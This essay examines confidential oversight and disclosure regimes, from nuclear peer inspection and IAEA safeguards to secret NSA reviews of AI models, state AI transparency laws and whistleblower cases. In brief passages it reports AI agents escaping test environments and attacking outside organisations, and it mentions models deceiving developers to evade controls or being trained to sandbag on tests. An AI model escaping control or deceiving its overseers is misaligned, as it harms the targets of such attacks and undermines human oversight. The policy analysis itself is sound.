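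Companies could let outsiders check whether they have published every model report they promised, without revealing anything sensitive. They would have to promise a report with fixed headings for every new model, due on the day the public can first use it, whatever they call the release. Under a heading such as weight security, a company could say that the details are confidential and name the outside body that has seen them, so that readers could tell confidential information from information the company had failed to report.

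## Inspectors who see secrets and do not publish them

An organisation can keep secrets and still be accountable if someone with authority can inspect it. Confidential oversight is inspection by a body that sees secret information but does not publish it. Its value depends on who may inspect, what they may ask, who receives the findings and what happens to an organisation that fails. The American nuclear power industry has run such a system since 1979, alongside a government regulator that works mostly in public.

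### Peer inspection of nuclear power stations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that obeying the government's rules was not enough to keep plants safe, and told the industry to set and enforce its own higher standards. The electricity companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO has no legal power over its members, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept its power to license plants, inspect them and fine their owners.

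*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a GAO audit for Congress, found that INPO inspected each plant about once every 17 months. Its teams include experienced operators from other plants, who watch crews at work and question staff and managers. They judge the plant against INPO's own objectives, which are broader and more demanding than the government's. INPO tells the company where it falls short but lets it decide how to improve.

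INPO also grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. It has never published the grades, but it has shown them to the industry's chief executives at their annual meeting, so executives whose plants did badly had to face their peers.

Those people had good reason to care. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all American reactors share the cost of compensation after a serious accident at any one of them. Another accident could also have turned the public against the whole industry. The plants' property insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, belongs to the electricity companies, receives INPO's reports and considers the grades when it sets premiums. A bad grade can therefore raise a company's premiums even though the public never hears of it. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, says a plant that left INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

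In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told the inspectors it stations at each plant to read every report by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and check that the company had reported any serious safety problem. The inspectors may not keep or copy the reports, or base regulatory action on them, so if a report reveals a danger, the NRC has to establish the facts for itself.

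INPO's private pressure sometimes worked only after a public regulator had acted. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the management to change. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a harsh assessment of its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

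### Did INPO make plants safer?

In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, Rees credits self-regulation with transforming safety at American nuclear plants after Three Mile Island. The plants' performance certainly improved, with output rising from less than 60% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 90% in the 2000s, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. Output is only an indirect measure of safety, but operators have more chances to make a dangerous mistake at a plant that keeps breaking down.

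It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every American nuclear operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. In the same period, the NRC tightened its rules, some of the worst plants closed, and many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which rewarded plants that ran reliably. In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's representative called the improvement "pretty remarkable" but gave most of the credit to the companies' own staff.

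INPO also missed at least one serious danger, which the NRC missed too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's thick steel lid.

### The public's objection

People who live near a plant cannot read INPO's reports on it or learn the plant's grade. INPO told the auditors that publication would make plant staff less candid, and that companies would become defensive and aim to satisfy the rules instead of exceeding them. A federal court accepted a similar argument in 1990, when it let the NRC withhold some of INPO's reports from a campaign group that had requested them.

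The argument is reasonable for judgements about how a plant could exceed legal requirements, but weaker for warnings about faults. The NRC normally publishes a notice when a fault at one plant might also exist at others, and it was issuing about 90 a year. In about 12 cases over two years, it wrote no notice because INPO had already warned the industry in private. One case involved badly set relief valves at three plants. The companies knew of the problem, but the public did not learn that the regulator considered it relevant to other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices even when INPO had sent its own warning.

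Confidential inspections can also displace public ones. In 1981 NRC teams made ten special inspections of how plants were managed. The next year the agency began cutting these to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar work. In 1991 the auditors found no sign that the NRC was still relying on INPO in this way, but the two remain close and jointly prepared the American government's latest international safety report, the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026).

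AI companies would find INPO hard to copy. Most electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing their weaknesses to each other. AI developers compete for the same customers, and no law makes them pay for each other's accidents. The United States also has no AI regulator comparable to the NRC, which could close a plant when private persuasion failed. A law that made developers share the cost of a catastrophe would give them a stronger motive to inspect each other.

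### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the nuclear activities of states, which usually trust one another less than electricity companies do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons must let the agency verify that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The procedure, known as safeguards, works like this:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency information about the design of the facilities that hold it.
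2. Operators keep accounts of the material, much as a bank does with money. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to keep watch between visits.
3. The agency must protect commercial and industrial secrets. A state can reject a particular inspector, and can insist that inspectors read its most sensitive designs on the premises instead of taking copies away.
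4. The agency gives its findings to the state, and reports problems to a board of 35 governments. It publishes only a summary of its conclusions each year.
5. If the board decides that a state has broken its agreement, it informs the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The individual findings are mostly confidential, but anyone can read the rules on what inspectors may demand and what a state must declare. Reading designs on the premises would also suit AI, since testers can study a model on the developer's computers without taking a copy of the weights.

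Inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared under its safeguards agreement, but they missed a large secret programme to build nuclear weapons. They discovered it only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave the agency much greater powers there. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) notes that part of the programme was close to the research that inspectors had been checking.

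Iraq had mostly built separate, undeclared plants instead of diverting the material under inspection. An article in the IAEA's own bulletin acknowledges that without the war, the agency might not have found the programme until Iraq openly showed that it had a bomb. Even in 1991, the inspectors relied on governments that had studied overhead images to direct them to an army barracks where Iraq had moved some of its equipment. Iraq obstructed the inspection but admitted in July, after the agency's director general went to Baghdad, that it had been enriching uranium.

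A clean inspection had shown only that the declared material was where it should be. PNNL, an American government laboratory, explains that the agency's reporting rules and limited access had not equipped it to detect undeclared activities. Iraq and a dispute over North Korea's declaration led the agency to develop the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that it adopted in 1997. States that accept the protocol must declare more of their nuclear activities and admit inspectors to more places. The agency can also take environmental samples, which may reveal undeclared work. But states do not have to accept the protocol, and some have refused.

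Inspection is easier when a state wants to prove its honesty. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons and secretly dismantled them. Kelley (2023), who took part in inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, compares the three countries. Even in South Africa, inspectors had to work out what the programme had made before it closed, so they needed old records as well as access to buildings.

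AI inspectors would face a problem like the one in Iraq if a developer let them test the model it planned to sell but did not mention a more capable one in use inside the company. They would need a list of every large model the developer had trained and an independent way to check it, such as records of computer chips and electricity or reports from staff.

### Legislators and inspectors general in secret defence programmes

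The United States protects its most sensitive weapons projects as special access programmes, which have tighter rules than ordinary classified work. The Defense Department must report on them each year to the four congressional committees that oversee the armed forces and their budget, and must normally notify those committees before starting a new programme. For a few programmes, the secretary of defense can waive the full report and inform only the senior member of each party on each committee, eight people in all.

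These legislators can question officials, refuse funding and attach secret instructions to a spending law. But they cannot explain in public why they object, and staff without the right clearance cannot help them understand what they have heard.

The department also has an inspector general, an internal investigator who can examine its records and who reports to both the secretary and Congress. The secretary can stop an investigation to protect national security, but Congress must then be told, so legislators can at least ask why.

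In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA, part of the Defense Department, to intercept some Americans' international communications without a court's permission. The inspectors general of five agencies investigated the programme and reported in 2009 that the NSA's own inspector general had not gained access to it until August 2002.

The White House told a few senior legislators about the programme but forbade them to discuss it with colleagues or staff. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the leading Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, handwrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney. He explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not properly assess the programme without advice. He kept a sealed copy of the letter as evidence of his concern, but the programme continued. The public learned of it from the *New York Times* in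 December 2005, and the full intelligence committees received briefings only after that.

Legislators can also receive false reassurance. In April 1990 Cheney, then secretary of defense, told Congress that the Navy's secret A-12 attack aircraft was going well. By June the manufacturers had admitted it was late and far over budget, and he cancelled it the following January. A Navy inquiry found that people managing the project had known of serious problems before he testified. Cheney seems to have misled Congress because his subordinates had not told him the truth. That can happen in any large organisation, but secrecy made the mistake harder to catch because few outsiders were allowed to study the project.

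A legislator who heard about a secret AI model in a single briefing would be in much the same position as Rockefeller. Few members of Congress could judge a test of its hacking ability without technical staff.

### Testing of AI models in Britain and America

Governments began testing unreleased AI models in 2023 and 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute gets access by agreement with developers, tests the models for dangerous abilities and publishes some of its results. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, let readers compare an outside assessment with Anthropic's own claims.

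The American equivalent began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that it signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards so testers can see what the underlying model can do.

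The centre used to publish some of this work, including reports on security weaknesses in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting the centre. Officials had reportedly ordered it to stop publishing. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let publication continue as far as possible, because outside researchers and companies learn from the centre's results.

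By November the US centre for AI safety had stopped publishing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a centre with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It had also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials said the government had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could soften or suppress its findings, while others think closer ties to the president might bring it more money and influence. Both could happen, but because the centre no longer publishes, outsiders would struggle to notice if someone changed a finding.

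Private evaluators have less official backing but can be more open. METR, for example, publishes detailed reports on the models it tests, but it depends on companies for early access and cannot compel them to provide anything. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could take it into account. Companies also limit what their own staff may tell an evaluator, and these limits reportedly played a part in OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

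None of these testers can stop a company from releasing a model. An evaluator that finds a serious danger can warn the developer, the government or, if its agreement allows, the public. An AI developer that ignores a private warning may lose only the evaluator's goodwill, whereas INPO's members had to worry about how insurers, fellow executives and a regulator would respond.

### The NSA's unpublished reviews

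The American government has given a larger role to the NSA, which publishes very little. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directs several agencies to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack computers. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also help the government choose those partners, which get the model before the public does.

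The order calls this arrangement voluntary and states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. But Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a developer cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, even if it declines to hand over the model. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected to "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest".

The NSA wants broad access to AI models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency was talking to many developers, but he did not name them or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

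In the December Axios article that described the NSA's talks about cryptography, VandeHei reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". He also wrote that the Trump administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name the models, say which official made the decisions or explain what rejection meant. The report relies on one journalist's unnamed sources and doesn't establish that the NSA itself has blocked a release.

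The legal basis for rejecting a model is also unclear. In May, before the order, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that the administration had no authority to make developers submit models for vetting. Companies may have agreed to hold models back, or officials may have used some other law. Export controls are one possibility, since the administration temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in a dispute over them, but nobody has shown that this was one of the cases VandeHei meant.

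#### The secret framework

Officials finished the detailed framework for voluntary access in the summer and showed it to selected companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that they did not intend to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on it, reported that it requires secure storage for models under review and detailed records of who uses them. Several offices take part in each review. The framework does not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a risk to national security, and it excludes models whose weights anyone can download.

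The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued in September. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group believes the executive branch is deciding which companies may release products, and which customers get them first, without oversight by Congress or the public. This is an advocate's account, since Protect Democracy is suing and is a critic of the administration.

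On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records, which run to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small news site, summarises the government's list of them. One is the seven-page framework. Another is a draft of the executive order that discusses the legal authority for it. In the other 28, the government tells AI companies which partners officials have cleared for early access. The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the lists of partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. No court had ruled on those claims by early November.

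### When the oversight itself is secret

Some of this secrecy has a good purpose. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which abilities most worry American officials. Companies may also share more if they trust the government to protect their designs. These reasons apply to the test questions, the results for a dangerous model and a company's trade secrets, but less well to the procedure, the criteria for choosing partners or the legal authority for holding a model back.

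Secret rules cause practical problems even when officials act in good faith. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes a worry that companies left out of the August meeting will not volunteer for a review they know little about. Companies that attended can prepare for the review, which may give them an advantage. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fear that officials are quietly deciding who gets a head start. If an official delays one company's model for a bad reason, its competitors benefit, and the public cannot tell the delay from a justified one.

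The NSA has a conflict of interest here, as it does over encryption. Defense One, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the agency has used a version of Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency that benefits from a model's hacking ability may want to keep the model from the public longer than safety requires. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done so, but outsiders would be unlikely to see any if it existed.

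The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside check. It proposes that government-funded research centres, whose staff already hold clearances, assess the models first, and that the government publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centres take no money from AI developers, so they have no financial reason to favour one, but they are less independent of the NSA. One of those it suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre, has long done research for the agency. A useful second opinion would have to come from a centre whose budget the NSA does not control.

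Congress could ask the intelligence committees and the NSA's inspector general, who can already see secret files, to check whether officials applied the same threshold to every company. The surveillance case suggests that these overseers should be told promptly about each rejected model and be free to consult technical staff. They also need a written reason for each decision.

The government could publish some facts about its reviews without exposing a model or a test. Every year it publishes how many applications it makes to the secret court that approves surveillance for intelligence purposes, and how many the court grants. It could also publish how many AI models it has reviewed, how many it has delayed and for how long, and which law it relied on. If officials reject a company's model, they should give the company their reasons and let it appeal to someone outside the NSA. Otherwise the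 company may be unable to correct a mistaken test result, or may resubmit a dangerous model with the same fault.

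## Laws, funding conditions and whistleblowers

A legal duty to disclose can put more pressure on a company than an evaluator's private warning, but only if someone can discover a breach and impose serious consequences for it. The size of the penalty in the statute is by itself a poor guide to that pressure, since the FDA could fine someone millions for an unreported clinical trial but has never fined anyone. Texas A&M University, by contrast, lost months of work in 2007 because it had not reported infections in its laboratories.

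### How Texas A&M lost permission to work

American laboratories must register with the federal government before they handle "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on an official list of serious threats. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can suspend a laboratory's registration. A laboratory that discovered an infection had to report it immediately and file a form within seven days, according to Scoop, a New Zealand news site.

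In February 2006 a Texas A&M laboratory worker caught brucellosis, a livestock disease that gives people a fever, during experiments with *Brucella* bacteria. The Dallas Morning News (2007) reported that three researchers had tested positive that April for exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever. None of them fell ill. The university reported neither incident at the time.

Edward Hammond's Sunshine Project, which had surveyed biosafety committees by fax, used the Texas public information law to ask for Texas A&M University's records. According to one of the group's press releases, *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever)*, its requests began in October 2006. In April 2007 the university released e-mails about the *Brucella* infection and reported it to the CDC, a year after confirming the illness.

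The CDC stopped the *Brucella* research that month. On 30 June it extended the order to every select agent at the university, and a spokesman said in CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* that the agency had never issued such a broad suspension. CDC inspectors then found many problems besides late paperwork. EHS Today's *University Agrees to Pay $1 Million for Lab Safety Breaches* (2008) lists missing vials of *Brucella*, unauthorised workers with access to infectious agents, and improper storage of agents and infected animals.

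Texas A&M argued that its health policy at the time did not require it to report mere exposure to Q fever, but CDC investigators disagreed. The university gave no reason for its late *Brucella* report, which itself indicated that the university should have notified the agency immediately, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports*.

In February 2008 the university agreed to pay a $1 million fine, then a record for such violations. Its new president, Elsa Murano, had proposed the sum herself. She said in CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* that she did so because she wanted the biodefence work to resume sooner. By Hammond's figures, the fine equalled about three years of the university's federal grants for *Brucella* research, but Murano evidently thought a longer suspension would cost more. The university also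 had an $18 million federal contract for biodefence research and hoped to win another for a national laboratory.

The CDC could act quickly because it did not have to prove its case in court before stopping the work. But it acted only after Hammond found the documents, 14 months after the infection, and he could get them only because Texas A&M is a public university. A private company has no duty to answer such requests for records. The Sunshine Project suspended operations in the month of the fine, which left one less person checking on other universities.

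### What a funder can withdraw

An American agency that funds research can hold back payments, refuse to cover particular costs, end a grant or reject future applications. In serious cases the government can bar an institution from all federal grants for a period. Under the False Claims Act, an institution that knowingly gives false information to obtain or keep federal money can also owe three times what the government lost. A private person who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

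Joseph Thomas, a former laboratory analyst at Duke University, sued the university over falsified data in lung research, alleging that it had used the data to win and keep federal grants. Duke settled in 2019 for $112.5 million, of which Thomas received $33.75 million. NIH had imposed extra checks on Duke's grants before the settlement. The case concerned false reports rather than missing ones, but an institution that falsely certifies that it has met a disclosure rule runs a similar risk.

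Funders rarely use their power to end grants. Cutting off a university over a violation stops research the funder wanted, and most of the people who lose their jobs had nothing to do with the violation. Suspending one project or demanding extra paperwork does less damage, so the threat to do so is more credible.

None of this works well against companies that fund their own research, such as Genentech in 1976 or frontier AI developers now. The government buys AI services and could make disclosure a condition of its contracts, but a developer could refuse the contract and keep its private customers. A licence like the one the CDC suspended would cover these companies too, because it applies to anyone who does the dangerous work, regardless of who funds it. The United States has no such licence for frontier AI.

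### Thomas Drake and the limits of protection in secret work

Joseph Thomas could tell a court what he had seen, but an insider in a classified programme may commit a crime by telling anyone without a clearance. The law therefore protects such insiders only when they report through a few official channels.

Thomas Drake was a senior official at the NSA. He believed that Trailblazer, the agency's project for analysing electronic communications, was wasting money and that the NSA had rejected a cheaper system that protected Americans' privacy better. He raised this with his superiors and with congressional investigators. In 2002 several of his allies complained to the Defense Department's inspector general, and Drake became an important witness. The inspector general's report criticised the NSA's handling of the project but was secret. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after spending more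 than $1 billion by outside estimates.

Drake had meanwhile started talking to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter. He said he took care to share nothing classified. The FBI searched his house in 2007, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten crimes that carried up to 35 years in prison. Most of the charges concerned documents he had allegedly kept at home. The case collapsed days before the trial in 2011. Drake pleaded guilty to a minor computer offence and received a year's probation and 240 hours of community service. By then he had lost his career and his savings and was working in an Apple shop.

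The law gave him little protection. The main American whistleblower statute excludes the intelligence agencies. A 1998 law let their employees take urgent concerns to Congress through an inspector general, but it gave them no remedy if their superiors retaliated. A presidential directive in 2012 and a law in 2014 partly filled that gap by forbidding reprisals, including the removal of a security clearance, which usually means losing the job as well. Enforcement remains largely inside the government, because the Supreme Court decided in 1988 that judges and outside boards should generally not second-guess decisions on clearances.

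The newer rules might have protected Drake when he complained to the inspector general, but they still don't protect anyone who gives classified information to a journalist. This matters for AI because the NSA has considered requiring clearances for sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies. Employees who now risk dismissal for talking to an outsider would risk prosecution as well.

### Disclosure laws for AI developers

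In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for whistleblower protections. They said broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* quotes their argument that without effective government oversight of the companies, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". The signatories asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

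California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gave them part of this when it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act also require disclosure. The table compares the rules for the most capable models.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
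| Developers must publish | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework | A summary of training data; most safety documents go only to regulators |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
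| Outside audits | None required | None required | The European Commission can test models itself |
| Insiders | Protection for safety staff who report to authorities or managers | No special rule; the state's general employment law applies | General EU whistleblower rules, which sometimes cover going public |

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027, imposes duties similar to those in the other two states' laws. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is also the first state law to require an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could find out whether a company followed its framework, which the public cannot learn from the framework alone. But auditors who depend on a company's fees may hesitate to report findings that would embarrass it.

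The framework duties in California and New York apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law also makes some voluntary promises legally binding, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and must not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. It can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the developer is bound by a framework it writes itself, it has a motive to keep the framework vague.

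California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A model that escapes its developer's control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue that both definitions exclude an AI agent that broke into another company's computers but injured nobody.

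### Enforcement so far

In the first public dispute over SB 53, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known. New York and Illinois have had nothing to enforce yet.

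The European Commission has gone further, though so far it has only requested information. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent questions to both companies in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

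Any case will have to overcome the AI Act's exemption for research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the companies' lawyers win, the Act will have little force while only the developer knows what a model can do.

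### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Hugging Face incident also led to a dispute over what employees may tell outside investigators. METR investigated at OpenAI's request and published its report in late August. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting by *The New York Times* that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and supplied data on only one week of the agents' activity. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees.

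Around the end of September OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang managed programmes for the safety team.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

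The researchers gave a different account in a public letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press and say that they contacted outsiders only as their jobs required. Their explanations differ:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
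- Balesni was seeking agreement among AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable to human monitors. The letter says that he discussed this work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang said the company blamed her for having access to an executive's e-mail. By her account, she had received that access for recruiting, had asked the technical staff to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes when she opened a sensitive message.

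EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes later *Wall Street Journal* reporting that OpenAI security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff reportedly found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, with the outside safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

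Both sides may be partly right. A company has good reason to object to disappearing messages, because it cannot check later what information left the company. The deleted messages might also have supported the researchers' claim that they shared nothing improper. Their letter says that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time", so they could have broken a rule, as the company understood it, in good faith. OpenAI has published no evidence that would let outsiders decide who is right.

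Whoever is right, the case exposes a weakness in outside evaluation. Evaluators learn much of what they need from employees, who can suggest which records to request and explain what the data mean, but the company under evaluation can dismiss those employees. If staff do not know which conversations are allowed, the cautious ones will say less than the rules permit, much as clerks at the Atomic Energy Commission withheld routine health checks in 1947. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

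California's law would probably not protect such conversations. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate. METR is a private organisation and is none of these. The law also protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks, and only if they reasonably believe that a specific and substantial danger exists or that the company has broken the law. An employee who explains a confusing log file to an evaluator may not believe either. Legislators could extend protection to communication with any evaluator the company has appointed.

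OpenAI has since made its arrangements more formal. On 16 November, it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with protocols for employee discussions, disputes and publication. Safety researchers said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell far short of the company's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it does not provide the employee-level access Altman had pledged, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody had forced OpenAI to act.

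### Fines beside company revenue

A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to need a framework under California's law. OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, or $1 million every 40 minutes. The maximum European fine, 3% of annual revenue, would have been about $390 million for OpenAI that year.

Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a company of that size $50 million in lost business, and that the company cares only about money. A single $1 million fine would not deter it from hiding the incident, even if discovery were certain. A $390 million fine would deter it if the chance of discovery were above about 13%. This comparison is too simple, because a company may commit several violations at once and customers may punish a cover-up more severely than the incident itself. Still, it suggests that the American fines will work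 mainly through bad publicity.

The power to stop an activity can matter more than a fine, as it did for Texas A&M. The European Commission can similarly restrict an AI model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. A developer that earns most of its revenue from one or two leading models would probably fear that more than any of the American penalties. Officials may be reluctant to use the power because customers who depend on the model would suffer too, and funders seldom end grants for the same reason.

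### Whether reporting duties discourage organisations from looking

An organisation can report only what it knows, so a duty to report may give it a reason not to look for incidents. None of the three Texas A&M researchers exposed to Q fever became ill, and the university knew of their exposure only from test results, so a laboratory that tested its staff less often would have had less to report.

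AI developers have the same incentive. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and New York's 72-hour deadline from when the developer determines that one has occurred. A company that investigates slowly can delay both. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their escaped agents themselves, and both may now face a European investigation. A developer with poor monitoring might never have noticed an escape.

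The strength of this effect remains unclear. In 2007 the CDC knew of only 15 exposures to select agents since the start of 2006 among the roughly 350 authorised facilities. The low number could mean that accidents were rare, that facilities hid them, or that nobody tested for exposure.

Regulators can weaken the incentive to avoid finding problems by requiring organisations to look for them. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to test them for dangerous behaviour, so a company that avoids testing breaks the law even if it has no incident to report. Regulators can also punish concealment more severely than the accident. Texas A&M could have avoided the charge of failing to report an infection by sending a form within a week of discovering it.

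American aviation protects people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation staff. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although accidents and crimes do not qualify. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and removes names before sharing them. The volume shows that people will admit mistakes when they have some protection, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the reports have prevented. Anonymity would be harder to arrange in AI because there are only a handful of leading developers, so a description of an incident might be enough to identify the company.

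California exempts AI incident reports from public records requests, and from 2027 the state's emergency office will publish a yearly summary without identifying companies. This confidentiality may lead developers to report more candidly, but anyone who tried to repeat Hammond's investigation would have to persuade an insider to talk.
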